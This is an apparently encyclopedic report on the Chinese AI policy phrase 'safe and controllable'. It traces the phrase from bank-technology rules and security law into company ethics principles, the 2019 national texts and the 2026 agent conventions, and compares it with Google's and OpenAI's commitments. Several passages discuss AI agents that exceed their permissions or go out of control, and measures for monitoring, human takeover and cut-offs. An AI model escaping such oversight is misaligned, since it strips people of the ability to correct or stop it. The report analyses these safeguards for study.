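# "Safe and controllable": Chinese companies' AI ethics principles and how they compare with Western safety frameworks

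## What "safe and controllable" means and where the phrase came from

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控, *ānquán kěkòng*) is a stock phrase of Chinese technology policy. Since 2018, Chinese companies, industry alliances and state bodies have put it at or near the top of their published AI principles. Baidu, the search company that became one of China's main AI developers, ranks it above all its other AI principles. Leading Western developers also make safety promises, but usually in longer documents that state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Comparing the two approaches requires first establishing what the Chinese phrase means, which is less settled than its frequent use suggests.

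"Controllable" is the harder word to interpret because it implies a controller and a danger, and the phrase specifies neither. The controller could be a product's user, the company that built it, a government, or people in general. The danger could be a foreign supplier, a hacker, a forbidden text, or an AI system that no longer follows human instructions. Chinese officials and executives have used the same four characters to refer to nearly all of these.

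### One Chinese word, two English ones

The first word, 安全, covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to distinguish safety, which concerns harm from accidents and malfunctions, from security, which concerns attackers, thieves and spies. In Chinese, a failing brake and a stolen password are both problems of 安全. The word also forms part of 国家安全, "national security". The second word, 可控, combines 可 ("can" or "-able") with 控 ("control"), much like the English "controllable".

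Translators therefore have to choose, and they have chosen differently. In November 2018 Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, gave an interview to a Beijing newspaper. In the English version by the China Media Project, which follows Chinese media, Li calls "security" the highest principle of AI and explains it as protecting customers' lives, property and privacy. *Baidu* (2025), a case study by EOS at Federated Hermes of an investor's talks with the company, translates the same principle as "safety and controllability". English readers would probably take the first to mean data protection and the second to mean something closer to keeping control of a machine. The China Media Project does not print the Chinese for Li's sentence, so Li himself may have left out "controllability".

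*Translation* (2019), by the American think tank New America, keeps both "secure" and "safe" in its English version of a draft pledge for the Chinese AI industry. It uses the clumsy but accurate phrase "secure/safe and controllable", and the explanation that follows says AI systems are to operate "securely/safely".

### Bank computers and network law

Chinese regulators applied the phrase to equipment before they applied it to AI. In February 2014 President Xi Jinping took charge of a new leading group for cyberspace affairs, and that September the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government departments issued Circular No. 39, on the technology banks buy. English-language accounts call its subject "secure and controllable" technology. The Chinese title, which appears in KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), contains 安全可控, the four characters that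 AI companies later adopted.

The commission and the industry ministry followed with detailed rules, No. 317, on 26 December 2014. According to a client summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, an appendix divided bank technology into 10 categories and more than 60 sub-categories, each with its own test of what counted as secure and controllable. Vendors generally had to set up research and service centres in China. They had to file the source code of certain products with the banking commission, and the intellectual property in certain products had to be owned or controlled by Chinese citizens or institutions. The risks in a product's supply chain also had to be controllable, which the firm thought might mean using more local vendors. Banks had to raise the share of secure and controllable products by at least 15% a year until it reached at least 75% in 2019, and spend at least 5%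 of their budget on research into secure and controllable systems. The commission would assess banks and vendors every year.

Even in this narrow field, more than one party had control. Some of the tests met banks' need for machines they could inspect and repair. But the source code went to the regulator, and the rule on intellectual property favoured Chinese owners whether or not their products were safer. The list as a whole best fits a concern that a foreign supplier might hide something in a product or stop delivering it.

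Foreign vendors objected at once, and President Barack Obama raised the dispute with Xi, according to the lawyers Chen, Han and Zhang. In April 2015 the regulators suspended the detailed rules. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, told foreign trade associations that parts of the rules did not fit China's national principles and positions and needed revision, but that the government would still require the commission to improve banks' security. By September many foreign associations, including the American Chamber of Commerce in China and the European Banking Federation, had joined in SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015).

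The phrase entered national law on 1 July 2015, in Article 25 of the National Security Law. The article commits the state to "the security and controllability" of core network technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors, in the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project (*National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2015). Article 59 provides for security reviews of foreign investments and of network products and services that might affect national security. Bodeen (2015) reported on the day the law passed that it gave no details of how China would reach these goals.

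After the clause on technology, Article 25 also commits the state to stronger management of the network and to preventing and punishing hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information". People who take "controllable" to mean controlled by the state can cite how close these clauses are. The grammar supports that reading less, because in the Chinese sentence 安全可控 describes technologies, infrastructure, systems and data, and the control of online content comes in a separate clause with its own verbs.

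The Cybersecurity Law came next, passed in November 2016 and in force from 1 June 2017, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes. Its drafters used a near-synonym. According to the official account of the second draft, legislators added a clause promoting network products that are 安全可信. DigiChina's bilingual version of that account, *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016), translates the term as "secure and reliable" in one sentence and "secure and trustworthy" in the next. Foreign business groups kept using "secure and controllable". In October 2016, Dawn's *Xi says China must speed up plans for domestic network technology* (2016) reported that foreign chambers found such rules, in industries from banking to insurance, vague and discriminatory. When the law passed the next month, the Macau Daily Times reported their fear that vendors would have to explain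 their products to the Chinese authorities, and quoted the CAC's Zhao Zeliang, who said that any company obeying Chinese law was welcome. The law did not cover AI until October 2025, when it gained amendments on state support for the technology, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025).

The older meaning stayed in use after AI companies took up the phrase, so in 2018 it could mean rather different things when applied to a desktop computer and to a self-driving car. In September 2018, two months before Li's interview, China published a national standard for rating how 安全可控 a general-purpose computer is, *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第5部分:通用计算机* (2018). Another part of the same series covers office software.

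### "Independent and controllable"

A similar phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. It is easy to confuse with 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") because the two share their last two characters and officials often want both. The Chinese text of the National Security Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015), uses the phrases in neighbouring articles. Article 24 calls for advanced technologies that are 自主可控, in a passage on China's own capacity to innovate, and Article 25 calls for networks and data that are 安全可控.

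Translators also disagree about 自主. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) sets out the arguments for "independent" and for "indigenous" in the related slogan 自主创新 (自主 innovation), which Chinese leaders have promoted since the 1990s. "Independent" fits Xi's 2018 speeches, in which he warned, after American sanctions, that China might be unable to buy core technologies. "Indigenous" fits the older, milder aim of moving Chinese industry into higher-value production. Under either translation, the danger comes from abroad.

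The danger that 安全可控 refers to depends on the context. A bank could take apart a foreign server, find nothing wrong with it and reasonably call it secure and controllable, though it would not be independent. An AI model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips would be independent, but it would not be safe if it helped anyone write a computer virus on request. The 2014 bank rules blurred the distinction between security and independence by making Chinese ownership part of the test for security, which is one reason foreign companies distrusted the phrase.

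### The 2017 AI plan

China's national AI policy seems to have adopted the phrase in 2017, though lesser documents may have used it earlier. One of the country's earliest AI strategies, a three-year plan from 2016, has a good deal on cybersecurity and expresses hope for a "green and safe" AI industry, but the word "controllable" does not appear in the English version, CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. By contrast, the wording appears in three places in the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released this plan on 20 July 2017 to set the country's AI goals up to 2030. The English below is from Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*.

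| Part of the plan | Chinese wording | English translation | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, on the strategic situation | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展 | "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" | The development of AI as a whole |
| II(4), on overall deployment | 应用上安全可控 | "applications are secure and controllable" | AI in use |
| V(4), on supervision and evaluation | 确保把人工智能发展规制在安全可控范围内 | "falls with the sphere of secure and controllable" | The development of AI, under regulation |

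The translators wrote "safe" in Part I and "secure" in the other two places. They also translated one compound, 安全监管, as "safety supervision" in a passage on international cooperation and as "security supervision" in a heading soon after. The translators were experienced specialists, and both words are correct. But an English reader can't use these words to separate the plan's safety policy from its security policy, because the difference in wording reflects the translators' choices.

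More importantly, the published English version of the passage in Part V leaves out the regulator. It says that AI development "falls" within a safe and controllable range, but the Chinese verb, 规制, means to regulate or to hold within rules. A closer version would be "ensure that regulation keeps the development of AI within a safe and controllable range". The surrounding text makes it fairly clear that the state does the controlling. It calls for supervision of the whole process, from the design of algorithms to the use of products, and for tougher penalties when companies abuse data, invade privacy or act unethically. Elsewhere the State Council set 2025 as the date by which China should be able to assess and control the safety of AI, using a word for control, 管控, that Chinese officials use for administrative control.

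The State Council was concerned with different dangers from those in the bank rules. Part I lists lost jobs, damage to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and strains on international relations, and Part V gives priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Neither list includes foreign suppliers. The State Council also wanted China to have its own technology, such as a self-driving platform that would be 我国自主的 ("our country's own"), but it addressed that aim in other passages and with different wording.

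Part I lists "safe", "reliable" and "controllable" as three separate adjectives. Two years later, in June 2019, a national expert committee on AI governance used the shorter 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") as the heading for one of the eight principles in its *新一代人工智能治理原则*. The announcement and the preamble also used longer versions that included "reliable", but the word order varied.

### Four kinds of control

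"Controllable" can describe four different relationships. One is between a user and a product. A bank controls its servers if its engineers can inspect, repair and replace them, and a driver controls an automated car if the car responds when the driver takes the wheel. This is the ordinary engineering sense, and few people object to it.

A company can also control its model, meaning that it can predict what the model will do, correct it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This control depends largely on how the company releases the model. A developer can quickly change or switch off a model that runs on its own servers. If it publishes open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone may download, it cannot change or switch off the downloaded copies.

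Under state control, the government decides which products may be sold, what companies must hand over for inspection, and what an AI system may tell the public. The filing of source code under the bank rules was an example of this control, as is the 2017 plan's goal of using regulation to keep AI within a safe range.

The last relationship is between humanity and AI. The fear here is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, whoever owns it. The 2017 plan touches on this when it calls for international study of 机器人异化, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "robot alienation". Under the 2019 draft pledge, humans should be able to take over a system promptly.

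These kinds of control can conflict. Open weights give users more control, because users can alter the model and run it privately, but they reduce the company's control and, to some extent, the state's. A chatbot that always follows the official line is under firm state control, but this does not show that it would refuse to help with a biological weapon, or that a far more capable successor would accept being switched off. A promise of 安全可控 that does not specify which kind of control it means could be true of one and false of the other three.

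### The bodies involved, and two kinds of document

Four Chinese bodies recur in this report. The CAC is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which drafted the 2019 pledge, is an industry body that CAICT and other institutions launched in October 2017. By mid-2019 the AIIA had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its council's 29 vice-chairs. New America thought it looked like "a pseudo-official organization", so companies' promises through the AIIA are not purely the industry's own.

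Developers make their promises in two main kinds of document. Ethics principles are a short public list of values that a company or body says will guide its work, such as fairness, privacy or being safe and controllable, with no test or procedure attached. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, the developer might test whether a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit to not releasing the model until safeguards are in place. Outsiders can at least partly check that commitment by asking whether the company ran the test and what it did with the result, whereas a principle gives them nothing definite to check. Plenty of Western companies have published lists of values, and the Chinese bank rules of 2014 attached tests, quotas and a yearly assessment to the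 phrase "safe and controllable", so the difference is not one between Chinese and Western ways of thinking. When Baidu published its AI ethics measures in 2024, EOS at Federated Hermes welcomed them and suggested adding "no-go" areas, uses of AI whose risk would be unacceptable. These would have given Baidu red lines, but the company would still have needed a test to tell when a model was getting close to them.

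## The ethics principles Chinese companies and industry bodies have adopted

Chinese companies began announcing AI principles at about the same time as their American competitors. According to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), OpenAI issued its Charter on 9 April 2018, Baidu's Robin Li discussed the company's principles in a speech on 26 May, and Google published its list on 7 June. Every major Chinese list since then has included control in some form, though its rank and meaning vary. Very few of the lists prohibit any particular use of AI.

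### Baidu's four principles

Li gave the speech at a government data conference in the province of Guizhou. Baidu has kept the same four principles since. The English wording in MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*, a reprint of a company press release, comes to this:

1. Above all, AI should be safe and controllable.
2. Innovation in AI should give people more equal access to technology and abilities.
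3. AI should help people learn and grow, and should not surpass or replace them.
4. Ultimately, AI should bring people more freedom and more possibilities.

Apart from the top principle, these are mostly hopes about what AI will do for people. The line about not surpassing people would stop Baidu from building any model that outperforms them, but the company has shown no sign of reading it that literally. Chinese press reports of the 2018 speech partly clarify what "controllable" meant. Li's example was a driverless car that hackers could turn into a weapon, so the danger came from an outside attacker, and the car's maker or user was the one meant to have control.

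Baidu presented itself the same way abroad. In October 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had founded two years earlier to develop good practice. The Partnership's announcement (Partnership on AI, 2018) gave Baidu's view that companies should take measures to ensure the "safety and controllability" of AI. As evidence, it cited a safety report that Baidu had published that July on its Apollo driverless-car platform, with recommended practices for mass-produced cars. The report covered a single product, in a field where safety engineering already had a long history.

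Baidu's membership in the Partnership on AI lasted less than two years. Wired reported in June 2020 that Baidu had left and that no other Chinese company had joined (*Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, 2020). The Partnership's director said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021 (excerpted in Slashdot, 2020). Cost seems a weak explanation, since Wired estimated that each corporate member paid a sum in the low to middle six figures, and Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told the magazine that China and AI had become a "hot potato" after Baidu joined. Baidu does not appear to have rejoined.

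Baidu took six years after Li set out the principles to publish an account of how it would apply them. EOS at Federated Hermes, the investor group mentioned in the previous section, first asked Baidu to publish AI principles in 2019, after attending a driverless-car trial at the company's headquarters. Baidu included Li's four principles in its 2020 environmental, social and governance report. EOS kept asking for governance principles until 2023, so it evidently did not think Li's four were enough.

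Baidu then set up a technology ethics committee. EOS dates it to November 2023, but SCMP's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee* gives October, citing the company. That same autumn the Chinese government made such committees compulsory for organisations doing ethically sensitive research, so Baidu may not have acted voluntarily. The "Baidu AI Ethics Measures" followed in August 2024. They build on the four principles and add oversight by the committee, continuing staff training, work on industry standards and contact with outside parties. These are concrete procedures for running the company, but they do not include the "no-go" areas that EOS asked for.

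### Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, explained its approach mainly in speeches. TechNode considered a December 2018 talk by Jason Si of the Tencent Research Institute the fullest public discussion of AI principles to come out of China. Si's scheme is called ARCC, which stands for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. TechNode also noted that by mid-2019 neither Tencent nor Baidu had formally published its principles, and that their representatives mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

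SenseTime and Megvii became known for facial recognition. Megvii issued AI application guidelines in July 2019, and SenseTime set up an ethics council in early 2020. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, adopted six principles and set up a committee in 2022.

| Company | Date | Principles | Place of control | What the company set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | May 2018 | Safe and controllable; equal access; helping people learn and grow; freedom and possibilities | First, as the "highest" principle | Ethics committee (2023); AI Ethics Measures (2024) |
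| Tencent | 2018 | Available; reliable; comprehensible; controllable | One of four | "Trustworthy AI" controls for agents, described in 2026 |
| Megvii | July 2019 | Legitimacy; human oversight; reliability and safety; fairness and diversity; accountability and correction; data security and privacy | Second, as "human oversight" | AI ethics committee |
| SenseTime | 2020 | Human-centred; controllable technology; sustainable development | One of three | AI ethics council |
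| Alibaba | September 2022 | People first; inclusiveness and integrity; safe and reliable; privacy; trustworthy and controllable; open governance | Fifth of six | Technology ethics governance committee with outside advisers |

Baidu is the only one of the five that puts control above everything else. Alibaba splits "safe and controllable" across two principles, pairing "safe" with "reliable" in one and "controllable" with "trustworthy" in the other. For Tencent, controllability means that humans stay in charge of AI, which is broader than Li's concern about hacked cars.

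Megvii came closest to a specific prohibition when it said in 2019 that it required customers not to turn its technology into weapons or use it for illegal purposes. The weapons ban is clear enough for an outsider to check, but the ban on illegal use is much weaker because it doesn't cover surveillance that the Chinese state orders. Neither Megvii's principles nor SenseTime's addressed sales to the police. In October 2019 the United States put both companies on an export blacklist, alleging that their technology had helped the authorities repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

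Tencent has since given the most concrete account of what "controllable" involves. In November 2026 Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of the company, described its rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. As Cui Shuang reported in Science and Technology Daily (2026), Tencent defines each agent's identity and permissions, blocks high-risk operations automatically, and can monitor an agent, intervene or stop it at any point. It also logs what data an agent reads and which tools it uses. Zhu gave no test results, but an outsider with access could test all of these measures, for example by giving an agent a forbidden operation and seeing whether the system blocks it.

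### Three collective texts in the spring of 2019

Between 25 May and 17 June 2019, three bodies published AI principles that overlap a good deal. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry, released the earliest, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The official list of endorsers contains universities, state research institutes and an industry alliance. TechNode reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed the principles.

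Seven of the 15 Beijing principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. The fourth research principle, "Control Risks", calls for continuous work on the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings. The last governance principle encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and of superintelligence. This was unusual for such a text in 2019, and it is one reason TechNode found the Beijing principles more substantial than those issued that month by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The principles also prohibit using AI against people or to harm them, but this prohibition is too general to settle whether, for example, a military drone or a police camera would break it.

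Six days later the AIIA put out its draft Joint Pledge for comment. Article 5, headed "secure/safe and controllable" in New America's translation, is the most detailed definition of the phrase in any of the 2019 texts. It contains four duties:

- AI systems should run safely, reliably and controllably throughout their lifecycle.
- Developers should evaluate a system's safety and potential risks.
- They should keep improving its maturity, its robustness and its resistance to tampering.
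- People should be able to supervise the system and take it over promptly, so as to avoid the harm that would follow from losing control of it.

The last duty is the most important because it gives control to people, states the danger, and describes an ability that a system either has or lacks. But Article 5 does not specify who should evaluate a system, by what standard, or which result should stop a release. This gap seems to have been recognized at the time, because in Article 11 signatories promise to make principles such as security and controllability more measurable and to build the capacity to assess them.

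Article 5 is also hard to reconcile with Article 12, which encourages open-source platforms and tools. A developer can't take over copies that other people have downloaded. The conflict was less pressing in 2019, when few people expected a downloadable model to be dangerous. Since then, many leading Chinese companies have released their models with open weights.

Signatories would also have promised to obey the law and "relevant state provisions" and to accept society's supervision. The pledge included no penalty for breaking it. New America was unsure whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. The same alliance published the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed.

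On 17 June the national expert committee on AI governance issued eight Governance Principles, the fifth of which was "safe and controllable". Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually become possible to audit, supervise and trace. The committee dropped the AIIA's demand that people be able to take over a system. It asked instead for the capacity to assess AI safety and for 管控, the word for administrative control that the State Council had used in its 2017 plan. DigiChina translates this as "management", while the English version on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website uses "control". The emphasis therefore shifts from stopping a machine, as in the AIIA's draft, to inspecting it, which regulators can do as well as companies.

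The two translations also differ on whether anything is forbidden. DigiChina's version says the parties should "prevent" the use of AI for illegal activities, while the other says such use "should be strictly prohibited". The difference matters little in practice because the activities are already illegal. The committee also called for a ban on abuse and malicious applications but gave no example of either.

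### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The same expert committee issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. The fourth of the six basic norms is to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). It gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to halt an AI system's operation at any time, and it requires that AI always remain under human control. The committee had left out the takeover rule in 2019, and the 2021 norms include a stronger version that makes it a right of the user.

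The committee did not say how far the right to halt "an AI system" extends. The right is easy to apply to a chatbot on one's own phone, but much harder to apply to a traffic system or a bank's credit model, which affects people who cannot switch it off.

The Norms also forbid people to use AI products that break laws, ethical rules or standards, to use AI for unlawful activities, and to endanger national security, public security or safety at work. This list is longer than any the companies had drawn up, but it mostly describes harms to the state and the public in general terms, and it does not identify any AI capability that a developer should refuse to build or release.

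### The Wuzhen convention on AI agents

The most recent collective text, the *Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development*, deals only with agents. Twenty organisations issued it on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. New America translated the Chinese word for "convention", 公约, as "joint pledge" in 2019. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the drafters, including the state research institute CAICT, Tencent, Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, Douyin, Huawei, Xiaomi, Baidu and several security firms. The model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are not among the 18.

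The convention's eight measures cover trust between agents, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, use in industry and wide access, according to the English summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Much of this is industrial policy. In the clauses printed in 每经网's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026), the signatories commit to common technical standards, cheap tools for building agents, and showcase applications in existing factories and businesses.

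The security measure is more specific than Baidu's principle or the national ones of 2019. According to Science and Technology Daily, signatories are to build systems for assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents as they run, controlling their behaviour, and cutting them off when something abnormal happens. They will also share information about risks and deal with incidents jointly. The dangers include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or go out of control. The Chinese term for the cut-off (熔断) suggests a circuit-breaker, which is an apt comparison because a breaker acts without waiting for people to decide. But a breaker needs a threshold, and the published measures do not set one. Signatories promise only to "strive" to ensure that the sources of models and plug-ins are reliable.

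The Payment & Clearing Association of China issued a stricter convention, on agent payments, on 24 August 2026 for its members, which include banks and payment companies. Before a member opens a service to the public in which an agent itself starts payments, the member should report it to the association, assess it and test its safety, according to 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026). The member should also have human support, emergency procedures and a way to roll the system back. The general principles set no such conditions for release. These were probably easier to write for payments, a narrow field with licensed companies and measurable losses. A third text, on personal data, had appeared in July, with Tencent and Baidu among its first 31 signatories, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

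The Wuzhen signatories promised to take the lead in applying their convention and to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. The reports mention no inspector, deadline or penalty.

### Which came first, company wording or state wording

The state used the phrase for AI before any of these companies announced principles. Li's speech came ten months after the State Council's plan, and his audience at a government conference would have recognized the wording. Influence also ran from business to the state. In March 2019 Li, who was also a national political adviser, asked a plenary meeting of China's top advisory body for research into AI ethics and "top-level design" led by the government, as Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported. The national principles followed three months later. Li's request can't fully account for them, since the 2017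 plan had already called for ethical norms, but at least one large company was asking the state to write them.

The 2019 texts read as if their writers had seen one another's drafts. The AIIA's "maturity, robustness" repeats the Beijing wording. All three texts warn about data or platform monopolies, which is surprising from the AIIA, an alliance of large platforms. Both the Beijing and the national principles end by calling for research into the risks of more advanced AI, so that it will always benefit society. Zeng, who led the Beijing drafting, also sat on the national expert committee.

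By 2026 the state was more clearly in the lead. On 17 July the CAC published a global initiative on agents, 智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议 (2026), with the same themes of trust, interconnection and interoperability that later headed the Wuzhen convention. Both announcements describe the goal as an open, trusted, safe and inclusive (开放、可信、安全、普惠) agent ecosystem. 快科技 calls the convention a step in implementing a state policy document on agents, particularly its section on industry self-discipline. The companies wrote the convention with CAICT, and a federation of internet associations organised the work.

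In September 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The preface keeps "ensure safe and controllable" as a guiding principle and warns that AI may come to develop faster than people can foresee or control.

| Date | Who | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | "Safe and controllable" (安全可控) |
| May 2018 | Baidu | 安全可控, as the highest principle |
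| 25 May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | "Controllability", under "Control Risks" |
| 31 May 2019 | AIIA | 安全可控, with prompt human takeover |
| 17 June 2019 | National expert committee | 安全可控, with auditing and supervision |
| September 2021 | National expert committee | "Controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) |
| September 2022 | Alibaba | "Trustworthy and controllable" (可信可控) |
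| July 2026 | CAC | Agents to move from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous coordination" |
| September 2026 | TC260 | 安全可控, plus "preventing loss of control" |
| November 2026 | CAICT and 19 others | Guarding against agents that go out of control |

Alibaba's version reverses the two halves of the expert committee's phrase from the year before. The CAC's wording of July 2026 is more surprising because it presents "controllable interaction" between agents as a stage to move beyond, towards agents that coordinate by themselves. The CAC also wants safeguards throughout the agents' lifecycle, so officials who value control evidently value capable agents as well. Li had made a similar pairing in June 2023, when he called for a strategy that "coordinates technology advancement and safety controls" (China Daily, 2023).

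### Google's principles and the OpenAI Charter

Google's June 2018 list of values is the closest Western equivalent to Baidu's. It is longer but not much more exact. Pichai (2018) gives seven aims in *Google 的AI*, the Chinese version of the announcement: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these principles. Under accountability, Google promised to keep its AI under appropriate human direction and control.

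The real difference was a second list, of four things that Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's exclusion of weapons was specific. Pichai, its chief executive, said the company would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The rule on overall harm let Google weigh the risks and benefits itself. Even so, an employee or journalist could argue that a particular contract broke the list, which would be hard to do with "safe and controllable". Google's *Our Principles*, a bilingual page for Chinese developers, also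 included the phrase "specific application areas we will not pursue".

In February 2025 Google withdrew the four exclusions and replaced its 2018 text with three broad headings on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It kept references to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Since then Google's general principles, like Baidu's, have not ruled out any specific use.

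The OpenAI Charter, published in English and Chinese, differed in that it was more about a future technology than current products. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly, which is as general as anything in the Beijing principles. OpenAI also made an unusual commitment that has no counterpart in any Chinese list. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger, but left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

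TechNode described OpenAI, the Charter's publisher, as a non-profit, but in October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit foundation. OpenAI put its bans on particular uses into usage policies separate from the Charter. In January 2024 it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from those policies but kept one on developing weapons. By 2025 OpenAI and Google had moved their most specific safety promises from their general principles to frontier safety frameworks.

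## The Chinese case for putting control first

The companies and committees in the previous section mostly asserted that AI should be safe and controllable, without arguing for it. Chinese leaders, state media and state-linked experts have made the argument elsewhere, most fully in 2026. They argue that people will not trust or adopt a technology they can't control, so development and security have to advance together. In their view, control must cover an AI system's whole life, because a check at release misses whatever goes wrong later, and humans must keep the final say throughout.

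### Trust and adoption

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the speech that opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) made four proposals for governing AI. The second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控). In the Chinese text, this proposal begins by calling for AI to become a "trustworthy tool" (可信工具) for humanity. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the proposal published two days later by the state news agency Xinhua, explained "trustworthy" as safe, reliable and controllable. It added that the aim was to help AI develop in a healthy and orderly way, not to shackle it.

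The news agency's website Xinhuanet and the state research institute CAICT had already made a commercial case for safety in June, when they published a safety guide for assistant agents, described in Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). They argue that safety has become a core asset rather than a cost, because it wins users' trust and sets a product apart from its competitors. The guide has five safety levels, from L1 for basic compliance to L5 for agents that can withstand advanced and persistent attacks. Assessors would award a level after reviewing documents, checking configurations and trying to break into the agent. A hospital or bank that can't inspect an agent's inner workings could then buy one whose level suits the risk.

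This argument is sensible, and it has held for other products, such as cars with crash ratings. But Xinhuanet has an interest in making it, since the article also promotes the agency's own news archive as a "trustworthy knowledge base" for agents. No one here offers evidence that people wait for control before they adopt AI. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that more than 600 million people in China already use generative AI, and many of them presumably started before agents had safety levels. The argument is stronger for agents that can spend a user's money or change a patient's record, where one bad experience does much more harm than a wrong answer from a chatbot.

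### Why development and security should go together

In the standard official phrase, China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua went further in its commentary, arguing that speed and steadiness support each other.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, gave a fuller explanation on state television in September, in CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen accepted that safety and innovation usually conflict, but proposed a "dynamic balance" in which regulators would demand strong safeguards where the risk was high and relax them where it was low. Wen also argued that unsafe innovation does more damage as it advances, so it may not be effective innovation from society's point of view.

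Wen's first point is a good answer to the objection that every safety rule slows every product. A translation app shouldn't need the same approvals as an agent that operates a power station. Western frontier safety frameworks also call for stronger safeguards as the danger increases. Wen's second point is less persuasive because it depends on who bears the damage. A developer can profit from a product whose harms fall mostly on other people, and then safety and commercial development conflict.

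### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The most detailed official text behind the argument is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three annual versions. The committee released the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024 to carry out a global governance initiative that China had announced the year before. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a "toolbox" of risks, principles and countermeasures, not a new hard law. The second version followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure, refined the classes of risk and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China.

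TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, and a number of companies. A Reuters article published the same day in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traced how earlier versions dealt with loss of control.

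| Version | Main additions | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
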